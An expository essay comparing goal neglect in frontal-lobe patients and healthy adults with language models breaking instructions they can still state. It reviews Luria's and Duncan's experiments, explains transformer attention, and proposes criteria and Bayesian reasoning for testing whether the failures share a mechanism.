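# Do language models and frontal patients lose track of instructions for the same reason? Criteria and evidence

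## What is goal neglect, and what resembles it in language models?

Goal neglect is a failure to act on a task requirement that one has understood and can still state. The psychologist John Duncan and his coworkers named it in the 1990s. Clinicians had already described the behaviour in frontal patients, who have damage to the frontal lobes of the brain from stroke, tumour, injury or surgery. Duncan's group showed that it also occurs in some healthy adults. Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, compare the experience to a requirement slipping one's mind. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, also break instructions that they can repeat on request. It is not known whether the two failures share a mechanism or only a symptom, and testing this requires a fairly exact description of both.

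In September 1962, researchers at a Moscow neurosurgical hospital tested a 43-year-old office worker with a large tumour pressing on her frontal lobes. They told her to tap once when she saw a cross, and she repeated the instruction. When they showed her a cross, she did nothing. They went over the instruction again and asked what she had to do when the cross appeared. She answered, "Tap once," but when it appeared she again did nothing. A little later they asked whether she had done it, and she said she had tapped once. Luria, Pribram and Homskaya (1964) published the exchange, along with about sixteen other bedside demonstrations, in *An experimental analysis of the behavioral disturbance produced by a left frontal arachnoidal endothelioma*.

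Here is a made-up but ordinary example with a language model. A company gives its support chatbot two pages of instructions, including a rule against numbered lists. A customer asks how to reset a router, and the chatbot answers in six numbered steps. The customer then asks whether it has any formatting rules, and it correctly replies that it must not use numbered lists.

### Luria's patients

Alexander Luria, the Soviet neuropsychologist who led the Moscow sessions, reported many such mismatches between what patients said and what they did. *Characterising goal neglect by investigating the effects of complexity and task structure* (Biondo, 2017) describes one in which Luria asked a frontal patient to press a button when a light came on. The patient could recall the instruction but did not press the button. *The central executive component of working memory*, by Duncan and Baddeley, gives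 another version, in which the patient is supposed to raise a hand. When the light comes on, the patient says "I must raise my hand!" but makes no attempt to raise it.

The 1964 protocols are more informative because they also record what the office worker could do. She raised her hand or closed her eyes when told to, and she copied single finger positions without trouble. She made errors when the correct response differed from what she was shown. When told to tap twice each time the experimenter tapped once, she soon reverted to tapping once and said this was correct. When told to respond to a raised finger with a fist, she said "I will raise my fist" while raising a finger.

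In another task she had to lay out draughts pieces in a repeating pattern of one black and two whites. She said the pattern correctly but laid out something else. The researchers then gave her a sign with the colour words written in the right order and asked her to follow it. She looked at the sign but went on laying out a row that had nothing to do with it. She got the row right only when they wrote "black" in black and "white" in white, and she did so by copying the colours.

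Luria's explanation was that children first act on other people's spoken instructions and later on their own inner speech, and that frontal damage removes the control that speech has gained over action. The case is a weak basis for any precise theory, though, because the tumour was very large and swelling had spread through the whole left hemisphere, as Luria and colleagues acknowledged. The patient also tended to echo whatever people said to her, so her repeating an instruction is weak evidence that she understood it. Her answers to questions are better evidence, and so is a separate check in which she had no difficulty naming up to twelve symbols in a row and then picking out the one the researchers had told her to keep in mind.

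### The letter-monitoring task

Except in a few dramatic cases, the mismatch occurs unpredictably, which makes it hard to study. Duncan therefore used a task that produces it often enough to measure.

In the version that Duncan and Baddeley describe, pairs of characters appear side by side in the middle of a screen, one pair every 400 milliseconds, with thirteen pairs in a trial. Some pairs are letters and the rest are digits. Before the pairs begin, the screen shows either WATCH LEFT or WATCH RIGHT, and the person must read aloud the letters on that side, ignoring the digits and everything on the other side. After the tenth pair, a plus or minus sign appears in the centre for 200 milliseconds. A plus means "watch the right side" and a minus means "watch the left side". The sign agrees with the opening cue on half the trials, and on the other half the person has to switch sides. Two more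 pairs of letters follow, and the letters the person reads aloud show which side they are watching.

Biondo reproduces a sample trial. The opening cue is WATCH RIGHT, and the letters on the right are R, E, H, M and Q. If a plus sign then appears, the person should continue on the right with C and U. If a minus sign appears, the person should switch to the left and say X and F. Someone who neglects the sign says C and U in both cases.

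A person who ignores the sign and always stays on the same side still gets half the trials right. The researchers therefore scored trials in sets of four, each containing every combination of starting and finishing side. To pass a set, a person had to succeed on at least one trial that required a switch and at least one that did not.

The experimenters also checked that participants knew the rule. After a practice trial, they asked each person what to do on seeing a plus and a minus, and they repeated the explanation and the practice until the answer was right. Two slips of paper stayed on the table throughout, one reading MINUS to the person's left and one reading PLUS to the right. After the first block of twelve trials, they asked for the rule again.

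Of 90 healthy adults, 73 picked up the task fairly quickly. Fifteen failed all three sets in the first block, and 14 of those 15 had stayed on the side where they began. All 90 stated the rule correctly at the end of the block. Duncan and Baddeley then gave the task to seven people with head injuries whose brain scans showed damage mostly within the frontal lobes, and five of them failed.

The neglect rate was 71 per cent among the patients and 17 per cent among the comparison adults, a gap large enough to take seriously. But there were only seven patients, so their exact rate means little, and the 90 adults came from an employment agency, so they were not a matched control group. Duncan and Baddeley also give no figures for whether the patients could still state the rule, which is half of the definition of goal neglect.

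Biondo credits the later work with patients to Duncan, Burgess and Emslie (1995), in *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*. By Biondo's account, the frontal patients did about as well as healthy controls up to the plus or minus sign. After the sign they made far more errors, mostly by carrying on with the first side. They could state the instructions before and after the task, but while performing it they neither hesitated nor tried to correct themselves. A year later, Duncan and colleagues wrote that neglect was "extremely common after frontal lesions" under the right conditions.

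### What brings it on, and in whom

The 1996 paper lists three such conditions: the task is new, it gives little feedback about errors, and it has several requirements at once. The letter task meets all three, and the early experiments provide some evidence on each.

Novelty mattered in the group of 90, where people who had once passed a set of four trials almost never failed a later one. The difficulty was in starting the behaviour. The screen also gives no feedback when a person has just read out the wrong letters. In a group of 41 people aged 60 to 70, the experimenters eventually began pointing out each mistake aloud, and everyone who had been ignoring the sign came to use it, so they had not simply been too slow to switch sides.

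The evidence on several requirements is more mixed. Duncan and Baddeley had 38 people do the letter task while also pressing one of two keys whenever a dot appeared above or below the streams. In the first block, people who heard the dot instructions first missed an average of 3.17 dot responses, while those who heard them last, after the long explanation of the letter task, missed 6.61. Neglect of the plus and minus signs did not depend on the order. The researchers suggested that order affected only the dot task because the few sentences about dots added little to what people had to absorb before the letter task, whereas the letter instructions added a lot before the dot task. They wanted a replication before relying on this result, since each group had only about 19 people. Later experiments separated the amount a person is told (the instruction load) from the amount a person must do at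 a given moment, and in several of them instruction load mattered more.

The healthy people who neglect rules are fairly ordinary. Biondo reports that they often look surprised and embarrassed when, at the end, they recite a rule they have just ignored. Children of about three do something similar. After sorting cards by colour, they are told to sort by shape and can state the new rule, but they keep sorting by colour. Neglect becomes common when the rules are harder. Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, taught 88 adults two tasks of five rules each and counted a rule as neglected when a person got fewer than a quarter of the relevant trials right. The average rate of neglect was 28 per cent, and in most of those cases the person could still recall the rule.

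Low fluid intelligence best distinguishes the healthy people who show goal neglect in the letter task. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve novel problems, and a typical test of it is Cattell's Culture Fair, which uses shapes and patterns so that vocabulary and schooling matter little. In one kind of item, the person chooses the figure that completes a grid, and must notice without prompting that the figures vary in, say, shape, elongation and shading. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on nearly all others, and Charles Spearman attributed this shared variance to a general factor he called *g*. Tests of novel problem-solving matter to psychologists because they track *g* more closely than most tests do. In the group of 90, almost everyone who scored more than one standard deviation below the population mean on the Culture Fair failed the letter task, and nobody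 who scored more than one standard deviation above it did. Few people scored at either extreme, so the pattern is less clear than these results suggest.

The link to the frontal lobes was controversial when Duncan proposed it, because frontal patients often have normal IQs. Duncan replied that the result depends on the test. The Wechsler scale, which clinicians use most, averages many subtests, each of which may be only weakly related to *g*. In 1995, Duncan and colleagues found that frontal patients with superior Wechsler IQs had deficits of 20 to 60 points on tests of fluid intelligence.

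Duncan explains neglect through the task model, the working description of a task's rules and facts that a person builds from instructions and uses to control behaviour. In *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour*, Bhandari and Duncan (2014) propose that each rule enters the task model as the person listens to the instructions. Capacity is limited, so as the model fills up its parts compete, and a weakly represented part may fail to control behaviour when it is needed. The person can still recite the rule because, on this account, explicit memory for a rule is separate from its representation in the task model. Bhandari and Duncan acknowledge that the task model is an unusual form of working memory, since it must hold a whole set of rules and last through the task, whereas working memory is usually described as holding a handful of items for a few seconds.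 They also found that neglect developed over the first few trials, as people turned the instructions into action, rather than while people were listening, as the earlier theory had assumed.

The proposed basis for all this in the brain is the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal regions that become active in many kinds of difficult task. It includes the inferior frontal sulcus on the side of the frontal lobe, the anterior insula, a strip along the inner surface including the dorsal anterior cingulate, and the intraparietal sulcus further back. Duncan and colleagues in 2012 cite imaging work in which activity in these regions rises as a person receives new task instructions, as one would expect if the regions were assembling a task model. In *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage within frontal and parietal cortex*, Woolgar, Parr and colleagues traced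 losses in fluid intelligence to lesions in this particular set of regions. There is thus good evidence linking the network to fluid intelligence, but the evidence linking it to goal neglect is weaker, and Biondo calls the links indirect. The network also extends well outside the frontal lobes, and many frontal injuries miss it, so "frontal patient" is a rough label for the people the theory is about.

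### How a language model holds its instructions

A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again, so a 300-token reply takes 300 runs. The model has no separate stage for processing instructions and building something from them before it starts the reply.

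The prompt is everything in the sequence before the reply begins. For the support chatbot, it contains the company's two pages of rules, then any earlier conversation, then the customer's question about the router. The context window is the largest number of tokens the network can take in at once. In current models it is often hundreds of thousands or more, so two pages of rules occupy a tiny part of it.

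Information travels from the rules to the reply through an operation called attention. At each step the network computes a list of numbers, the query *q*, for the current position, and compares it with a corresponding list, the key *k*, for every token so far. The comparison gives each token *i* a weight:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

where *d* is the length of the lists. The network then takes a third list from each token, its value, and adds these up in proportion to the weights. A large model does this in dozens of layers, with many attention "heads" working in parallel in each layer, every head having its own learned way of computing queries, keys and values.

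So when the chatbot is about to begin its answer, its heads can draw on the words "do not use numbered lists" from two pages earlier, but they may not do so strongly enough. The weights within a head add up to one, so giving more weight to one token leaves less for the others. Even when a head puts most of its weight on the rule, its output is combined with other influences that may favor a numbered list. One of them is the customer's question, since instructions for resetting a router are very often written as numbered steps in the models' training text.

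Language models learn to follow rules through training. A network that has only learned to predict text may continue an instruction with another instruction, or with a complaint about it, if similar documents tend to continue that way. Developers therefore use instruction tuning, which trains the network further on examples of requests paired with good responses. They usually follow this with reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of output that earn high scores from human raters or automatic checks. The resulting tendency to follow rules is stronger for some kinds of rule than for others. Unless a developer adds separate software to block forbidden output, the model can always produce a token that breaks a rule.

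Throughout the reply, the text of the rule normally stays in the model's context. The chatbot's ban on numbered lists is there, word for word, from the first token to the last. People have no exact equivalent, since a listener has only the memory of a spoken instruction once the speaker stops. The nearest human cases are the two slips of paper in the letter task and the written sign that Luria's patient looked at and did not follow. They show that a reminder in plain view does not cure neglect. But each slip carried only one word of the rule, and to read it a person had to look away from a screen that changed every 400 milliseconds. A model does not have to look away from other text to attend to a rule at the top of its prompt.

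A model can sometimes lose an instruction when a long conversation or agent task outgrows the context window, because the surrounding software may delete the oldest text or replace it with a summary. Some models also restrict part of their attention to recent tokens. If a model breaks a rule after the software has deleted it, the failure is not goal neglect, because the model no longer has the rule. An experimenter can check for this by looking for the rule's text in the context. With a person, there is no text to check, so Duncan and Baddeley had to ask for the rule again at the end of the block.

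## Which mechanism might be shared, and what would show that it is?

Suppose an experimenter confirms that a patient can still state a rule and that the rule's text is still in a model's context, yet both patient and model break it. The causes may be unrelated, because many different processes can produce the same behaviour. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) call this the many-to-one mapping problem in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*. They recommend paying less attention to whether an animal or machine succeeds at a task and more to its signatures, the characteristic errors and biases that reveal how it processes information.

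### Three strengths of claim

The claim that models and patients fail "for the same reason" can mean that they show the same symptom, have the same functional limit, or share a mechanism. Two systems have the same functional limit if the same kind of resource runs out in the same way. They share a mechanism if corresponding parts carry out corresponding operations.

Two vans that won't start share a symptom, though one may have a flat battery and the other a blocked fuel line. A petrol van and an electric van that both run out of stored energy sooner when heavily loaded share a functional limit, but not a mechanism, because one burns fuel in cylinders and the other drives a motor from a battery. In *A Rubric for Human-like Agents and NeuroAI*, Momennejad (2022) complains that researchers use "human-like" inconsistently across a similar range, from imitating behaviour to hypotheses about how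 brain cells work.

The stronger claims cannot be dismissed just because a language model has no frontal lobes. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam argued that pain cannot be identical to one kind of brain state if an octopus, with a very different nervous system, can also feel pain. The idea that physically different systems can be in the same functional state is called multiple realisation. If it is right, neurons and computer chips could support the same functional limit.

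A shared mechanism is harder to establish, but it doesn't require the same material. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver (2000) described a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes. On this view, anyone who claims a shared mechanism has to name the parts and say what each one does. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1999) warned that examples of multiple realisation often look convincing because people describe the mental state coarsely and the brain finely. The comparison between people and models also depends on the level of detail. They obviously share a mechanism if it is described only as some information winning out over other information, and obviously don't if it is described in terms of individual cells. A useful description lies between these levels and covers where the rule is stored, how it is retrieved, what it competes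 with and how it comes to control action.

One difference is already apparent at that level. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct lists of two to four small programming jobs. They found 122 attention heads whose combined output encoded the next job before the model began writing it. When they copied this output from a Python program into a C++ program, the model usually wrote the same operation in C++. The encoding also lasted while the model wrote the code, which is puzzling because passing information to a later token uses up a layer of the network, and the layers soon run out. The researchers propose that the model keeps recomputing the goal from the task description in the prompt and the code already written, rather than carrying the goal forward.

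A person in the letter-monitoring task can't go back to the instructions, because they were spoken. So if human neglect is the loss of a rule from a temporary store, a model that recomputes its goals probably doesn't fail by the same mechanism. A shared mechanism is more plausible under the revised version of Duncan's theory. Bhandari and Duncan attribute neglect to difficulty in using instructions. In their account, a person making each decision has to retrieve the relevant rule, combine it with what is on the screen and keep the other rules from interfering. A model that recomputes its goal at every step has to do something broadly similar.

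The resemblance is between two theories, though, and both could be wrong. Sen Sharma and colleagues mostly studied tasks the model carried out, so their results don't show whether the encoding is weak when a model neglects a rule. The parts are also hard to identify, even in this one model. Performance stayed largely intact when the researchers cut the 122 heads off from the instructions, and fell sharply only when they cut off 250.

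### Rival theories of human neglect

Psychologists do not agree on what the human mechanism is. Duncan attributes lost instructions to a crowded task model, but Biondo reads the revised version of his theory as dropping the fixed limit on capacity and keeping only the competition between rules. If that reading is right, researchers looking for the same mechanism in models should test for interference between rules that belong to the same part of a task.

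Another explanation, from research on prospective memory, is that people fail to monitor for the moment when the rule applies. Prospective memory is memory for things one intends to do later, such as passing on a message when a colleague arrives. One influential theory, by Mark McDaniel and Gilles Einstein, holds that people sometimes watch actively for the right moment and sometimes remember the intention without watching. Watching takes attention away from their main task. Researchers can detect this by giving people the main task with and without the extra instruction and checking whether the instruction makes them slower or less accurate. On this explanation, all the rules may be intact, but the person isn't watching when the plus or minus sign appears.

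Michael Kane and Randall Engle emphasise executive attention, the ability to keep a goal active when something else pulls behaviour away from it. They connect it with working-memory capacity and with circuits in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe. The usual example is the Stroop task, in which a person sees a colour word and must name the colour of its ink. If most of the words match their ink, a person can forget the instruction, read the words and still be right most of the time, so the lapse shows only on the rare mismatches. *Goal neglect links Stroop interference with working memory capacity* (2012) reports that interference correlated significantly with working-memory capacity only in a print-based version where a high proportion of the trials matched, which fits the theory well. Because the task has only one short rule, "name the ink", crowding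 among rules is unlikely to explain the failure.

Stuss (2011), in *Functions of the Frontal Lobes*, assigns frontal functions to different brain regions and denies that there is a central executive. The dorsomedial frontal cortex handles energization, which is roughly starting and sustaining a response. The left dorsolateral cortex sets up the task, and the right dorsolateral cortex monitors it. Two other regions handle emotional and behavioural regulation and the integration of the other functions. Two frontal patients might therefore both recite a rule perfectly but fail to follow it for different reasons. One with damage on the left might never set the rule up properly, while one with damage on the right might set it up and then miss the moment to use it.

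If Stuss is right, frontal patients don't all fail for the same reason, so there is no single reason for models to share with them. Some of the functions are also easier to apply to models than others. A model might represent a rule weakly, or miss the point in a reply where the rule applies. It is much less clear what a failure of energization would be in a system that produces a token every time the software runs it.

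### When the errors occur

Biondo tried to distinguish crowded task models from lapses of monitoring by the timing of errors. People settle on a way of doing a task within the first few trials, so a faulty task model should cause errors early. Those errors should also come in clumps, because the person keeps working from the same faulty plan. Lapses of monitoring could happen at any point, so the errors they cause should be more scattered.

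To measure the scatter, Biondo took the trials on which a person could neglect the rule and divided them into runs of correct responses and runs of neglect. If $y_i$ is the length of run *i* as a fraction of all these trials, the measure is:

$$H = -\sum_i y_i \ln y_i$$

Two people might each neglect the rule on 5 of 16 trials. If one person's errors fall on trials 1 to 4 and trial 6, the runs are 4, 1, 1 and 10 trials long, and *H* is 0.99. If the other's fall on trials 1, 5, 7, 12 and 14, there are ten short runs, and *H* is 2.13. A lower *H* means the errors are more clustered. *H* also tends to rise with the number of errors, so Biondo controlled for that number statistically.

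In one task, people judged whether faces looked happy or sad and had to switch to a different rule when certain cues appeared. Errors were more clumped among people who made most of them early than among those who made most of them late (p = .004). The result did not replicate in a version of the letter-monitoring task (p = .494). Biondo tentatively concludes that both explanations are partly right, with faulty task models causing most of the early neglect and poor monitoring causing most of the later neglect.

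The failure to replicate may mean little, because the letter task supplied 22 sequences of eight usable trials, compared with 50 sequences of sixteen in the face task. The positive result is also open to doubt. Ordinary learning would also produce a cluster of errors at the start, although, as Biondo points out, it would not explain why some people did worse later on. Biondo had to exclude anyone who neglected the rule on every trial, since their errors have no spread to measure, and these people best fit the idea of a faulty plan. Biondo also allows that a task model might lose a rule and regain it during the task, which would produce scattered errors too.

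Someone could run the same analysis on a model in a long conversation, but I expect it would be even less informative. A model's earlier replies stay in its context and it tends to imitate them, so breaking a rule once makes it more likely to break a rule again, whatever caused the first failure.

### From three criteria to four

Psychologists face a smaller version of the same problem whenever they invent a task, because they have to decide whether errors on it are the same kind of failure as errors on the letter task. Bhandari and Duncan noted that other researchers had used "goal neglect" for errors in various tasks, and that it was unclear how closely these were related. They used three criteria to link their own new task to the earlier findings:

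- People grossly fail to follow the rules, and these failures correlate strongly with fluid intelligence.
- The complexity of the instructions limits performance, rather than the complexity of the individual trial.
- Poor recall of the rules, which they tested at the end of each experiment, does not explain the errors well.

None of these would be convincing alone. A bored person can recite a rule and ignore it, and scores on almost any difficult test correlate with fluid intelligence. The criterion about instructions is the most distinctive, since most theories of mental overload predict that people do worse when they have more to do at that moment. The main human evidence for it comes from experiments in which some people learned rules they never had to use.

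With small changes, the same criteria can serve for comparing people with models, and a fourth is worth adding:

1. Neglect depends on instruction load rather than execution load.
2. Neglect correlates with general ability, across people and across models.
3. The person or model can still state the neglected rule.
4. The same interventions reduce or increase neglect in both.

The fourth criterion is needed because the other three only describe when failures happen and who has them. Craver has argued that to show a part belongs to a mechanism, one should change the part and see whether the behaviour changes, and change the behaviour and see whether the part changes. Changing the instructions is a milder version of this. If competition between rules causes neglect in both people and models, sorting the rules into clearly separate groups should help both. If it helps only people, the two failures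 probably have different causes.

Spared recall mostly shows that the failure is goal neglect, so it supports only the claim that models and patients share a symptom. Dependence on instruction load and correlation with general ability are evidence about whether they share a functional limit. Even a match on all four criteria wouldn't show that they share a mechanism, because two systems can respond alike to every change in their instructions and still work differently inside. Finding out whether they do would take experiments on their internal parts. Researchers can switch off chosen attention heads in a model, as Sen Sharma and colleagues did, but in people they mostly have to rely on damage that a stroke or tumour has already done.

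The criteria also need care when applied to models and patients. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* warns that tests designed for people often rest on assumptions that fail for AI systems. For example, a person who recites a rule must have remembered it, but a model can copy it from the prompt. The human criteria also come from work on healthy adults, so applying them to frontal patients assumes that the patients' neglect is a more severe form of the neglect seen in healthy people.

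A comparison between people and models is more persuasive if it predicts where they should differ as well as where they should match. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) makes both kinds of prediction about aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Yang and colleagues had 88 patients name 175 pictures and gave the same pictures to LLaVA 1.6, a model that handles images and text, after adding random noise to its weights. The model chooses between words partly by meaning, but it has no stage that assembles speech sounds. They therefore predicted that it would make errors of meaning, such as "dog" for "cat", on the same pictures as the patients, but they predicted no such match for errors that depend on sound, such as "mat" for "cat".

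Six of the eight response categories correlated across pictures, at 0.32 to 0.50. The two the researchers had expected not to match, sound-alike words and unrecognisable made-up words, correlated at only 0.11 and 0.08. The design is good, but the result has other possible explanations. Some pictures are hard for anybody to name, which would produce a correlation without any shared process. The group had also found earlier that the model makes fewer sound-alike errors than patients do, and rare errors are less likely to correlate.

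Yang and colleagues also point out that a model can match a patient's error rates exactly while failing on completely different items. The same applies to goal neglect. If a model neglected 71 per cent of rules, the match with the 71 per cent of Duncan's head-injured patients who failed the letter task would be an uninteresting coincidence. It would be much more interesting if models most often neglected the same rules that people do.

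### Other reasons why a model breaks a rule

People and models may share a goal-maintenance limit, a functional limit under which they can keep only so many rules in force, or under which rules weaken each other as they accumulate. Models also break rules for at least five other reasons, and whatever the reason, they may still be able to quote the rule afterwards.

Another possible cause is conflict between instructions. For example, the company bans numbered lists, but the customer asks for "step 1, step 2, step 3", and the model does what the customer asks. The instruction-load criterion can distinguish this from a goal-maintenance limit if the added rules conflict with nothing. Adding such rules should make the model follow instructions less reliably if the cause is a limit, but not if it is conflict. Telling the model which instruction takes priority is another way to distinguish them,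 because it should fix failures caused by conflict but do little for those caused by a limit.

Sometimes the conflict is only about how much of the reply a rule covers. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, took prompts that combined a writing task with a formatting rule, such as an essay in capital letters, and added a second task, such as a maths problem. Adding one maths problem reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance with rules about how to end the reply by 50 percentage points. Mittal compares this to a failure of prospective memory, since the model has to act on the rule long after reading it. But a model might reasonably end the essay with the required phrase and then solve the maths problem. The scoring program checked the end of the whole reply, so it would count this as a failure. There were also only six prompts for each type of rule. Mittal's other finding, that compliance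 with a ban on commas stayed high, is harder to explain this way.

Habits from training are another common cause. If the chatbot's habit of numbering router instructions is stronger than the rule against numbered lists, it should break that rule even when the prompt contains no others, and it should have no trouble with the opposite rule, "always use numbered lists". If the cause is a goal-maintenance limit, the chatbot should have little trouble with a single rule and more as rules accumulate, so varying the number of rules helps distinguish the explanations here too. A habit explanation could still fit a human parallel, because under Kane and Engle's theory, people make errors in the Stroop task when a strong habit beats a weakly held goal.

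A model may also favour the latest message, because developers train chat models to answer what the user has just asked. Repeating the rule near the top of the prompt would help distinguish this explanation from weak representation of the rule. The repetition should strengthen a weakly represented rule but make little difference to a model that favours whatever comes last. A reminder at the end of the prompt should help in either case, so it cannot distinguish the two. To test instruction load fairly, the experimenter also has to keep the critical rule at the same distance from the end while adding other rules.

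Distraction by added text is the hardest explanation to separate from a goal-maintenance limit, because every extra rule is also extra text. Mittal cites earlier work in which irrelevant sentences made models worse at maths problems. An experiment on instruction load therefore needs a comparison prompt with the same amount of text but no extra rules. If a page of company history lowers performance as much as a page of inactive rules, the drop is due to the extra text rather than the rules.

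Finally, a small chance of error in each sentence adds up over a long reply. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of breaking a rule in each sentence, independently of the others. It will break the rule at least once in about 5 per cent of five-sentence replies (1 − 0.99⁵) and about 39 per cent of fifty-sentence replies (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The longer replies fail more often only because they contain more chances to fail. If this explanation is right, neglect will depend on execution load, and extra rules will have no effect when the replies stay the same length.

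Instruction load is the most useful evidence for distinguishing a goal-maintenance limit from the five alternatives, and interventions help in some cases where load does not. General ability is less useful, because a more capable model would probably also be better at resolving conflicts, overriding habits and ignoring irrelevant text. Intact recall of the instructions doesn't distinguish a goal-maintenance limit from any of the five.

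### How far a result should change belief

Bayes' rule makes this difference between criteria precise. Let *S* be the hypothesis that people and models share a functional limit, and *D* the hypothesis that their failures have different causes. After a result *E*:

$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(D \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(D)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid D)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the result than the other. If both strongly predict the result, the ratio is close to 1.

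The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a shared limit (odds of 1 to 4), then learns that a model can still state the rules it breaks. The probability of this finding is 0.95 if the limit is shared and 0.90 if the causes differ, since the rules are in the prompt either way. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, which raises the chance of a shared limit from 20 to about 21 per cent.

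Now suppose they learn instead that neglect rises with instruction load and not with execution load. They give this result a probability of 0.8 if there is a shared limit and 0.3 if the causes are different. The ratio is about 2.7, so their belief in a shared limit rises from 20 to 40 per cent. If the experiment does not find this result, the ratio is 0.2 to 0.7, and their belief falls to about 7 per cent.

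The 0.3 is fairly high because distraction by added text could produce the same result. A comparison prompt with equally long but irrelevant text would largely rule this out. If it lowered the 0.3 to 0.1 and left the 0.8 unchanged, the same finding would have a ratio of 8 and raise belief to about 67 per cent. Repeating the experiment on several similar models would add less evidence than multiplying their ratios suggests. Ratios can be multiplied in full only when the results are independent under each hypothesis, and models with similar training are likely to behave in similar ways and be distracted by the same text.

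## In people, does neglect depend on how much was instructed or on how much must be done?

People neglect a rule more often when their instructions contain other rules, even rules they never have to use. Making the task itself harder usually has much less effect. The main complication from later work is that some extra rules increase neglect and others barely affect it.

### Rules that people learn and never use

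Duncan's group first showed the effect of unused rules in 2008 with the feature-match task, which Bhandari and Duncan and Biondo both describe. On each trial a person saw two digits side by side, usually with a coloured shape around each, and had three rules to follow:

- If the shapes differ in both colour and form, do nothing.
- If they match in colour or in form but not both, press the key on the side of the larger digit.
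- If they match in both, do nothing.

Participants should press the right-hand key when a 3 in a red square appears next to an 8 in a red circle, but should not respond when both digits are in red squares.

One group also learned to add together any digits that appeared without shapes around them and say the total. This group practised both kinds of trial, but before the main blocks the experimenters told them that bare digits would not appear. The other group never heard about bare digits. Both groups then did the same task, and the people who had learned the addition rule were much more likely to neglect one of the other three rules. A common failure was to treat double matches as single matches and press a key for them throughout the task.

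Both groups saw the same displays and chose from the same responses, so the difference can't come from what they had to do on any trial. But the first group had practised adding digits as well as hearing about it, and some of them may still have half-expected bare digits despite what the experimenters said.

*Goal neglect, fluid intelligence and processing speed* (Iveson, Della Sala and colleagues, 2017) summarises another experiment from 2008, which used the letter-monitoring task alongside a version in which people added up numbers. Some people heard the instructions for both at the start, while others heard each set just before they needed it. The first group more often ignored the sign telling them which side to watch. In the same series, Duncan's group made the task harder while people were doing it, by adding more targets or rules to use, and neglect did not increase.

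The feature-match result also holds in children. Roberts and Anderson (*Task structure complexity and goal neglect in typically developing children*, 2014) gave 66 children aged 7 to 11 a version of the task, teaching half of them three rules and the other half four. After the practice trials, they told the four-rule group to ignore the extra rule. That group still showed more neglect of the three shared rules than the three-rule group did.

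Biondo tested 64 adults in three groups to compare learning an extra rule with actually using it. The task was again to judge happy and sad faces and switch rules on cue. The extra rule applied to displays of three photographs, in which people had to say which of two blurred faces had the same expression as the face in the middle. One group of 24 never heard of this rule, another 24 learned it and then heard that it would not apply, and the other 16 learned it and used it on 16 trials.

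People who learned the rule without using it neglected the cues more than people who had never heard of it (p = .007, corrected for multiple comparisons). Using the rule as well made no detectable further difference (p = .45), but this finding is weak because the extra trials had no measurable effect on speed or accuracy in the happy-or-sad judgments either, so they may not have made the task any harder. The exact p-value for the first finding is also harder to trust, because Biondo initially tested 16 people in each group and then added eight to each of the first two groups. The main results were the same before and after the addition.

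Biondo saw the problem with the extra trials and ran another experiment with 32 people, covering the eyes and mouths of the faces with black rectangles. The rectangles appeared on 87.5 per cent of trials in one group and 12.5 per cent in the other. This time the ordinary work did get harder, and accuracy on the happy-or-sad judgments fell. But neglect barely changed, with people missing an average of 7.9 cues out of 32 when most faces had rectangles and 7.5 when few did. With 16 people in each group, and some people neglecting far more than others, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but the averages show no sign of one.

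### Which extra rules do harm

Duncan proposed in 2008 that all the rules in a set of instructions compete for room in one task model, so neglect depends on the total number of rules. Bhandari and Duncan tested this by giving people two sub-tasks at once and adding rules to one or the other.

In the simple form of one sub-task, the screen showed a motorbike with two letters under it. People had to touch the lower-case letter, unless there was a dot beneath it, in which case they had to touch the dot. The dot appeared on a quarter of the trials, and the main measure was how often people responded to it correctly. In the complex form, there were four pictures. A minus or plus sign in the centre told people to look left or right, and they had to find the motorbike on that side and ignore the car before dealing with the letters and the dot. The second sub-task had the same structure but used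 books instead of vehicles, bars instead of letters, and a letter T instead of the dot.

The two sub-tasks came up in random order, and each could be simple or complex. The experimenters scored the final response separately from the choice of picture, so someone who picked the wrong vehicle could still get credit for responding correctly to the dot. Participants had up to 20 seconds for each response, so they didn't have to hurry.

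In the first experiment, with 32 adults aged 40 to 67, people made more errors on the dot rule and its equivalents when the sub-task containing the rule was complex (F(1,31) = 12.72, p < .01). The complexity of the other sub-task made no difference (F = 0.02). If only the total complexity of both sub-tasks mattered, two extra decisions about books should have caused as many extra errors on the dot rule as two extra decisions about vehicles.

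Bhandari and Duncan ran the experiment again with 48 people to test whether people kept the sub-tasks apart only because the experimenter explained them one after the other. Half of the people heard mixed instructions, which explained how to choose a picture in both sub-tasks, then how to choose a letter or bar in both, and so on. This made no difference. The same-sub-task effect was at least as clear as before (F(1,45) = 19.95, p < .001), and the other sub-task again had no significant effect. People who had heard the mixed instructions often sorted the rules back into vehicles and books without prompting when they recited them.

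The most useful comparison combines both experiments and includes only tasks with one simple and one complex sub-task. These tasks have the same total amount of instruction and differ only in which sub-task has the extra rules. People responded correctly on 92.4 per cent of the critical trials when the extra rules belonged to the other sub-task, and on 82.8 per cent when they belonged to the same sub-task as the critical trials. The error rate was therefore more than twice as high when the extra rules were in the same sub-task.

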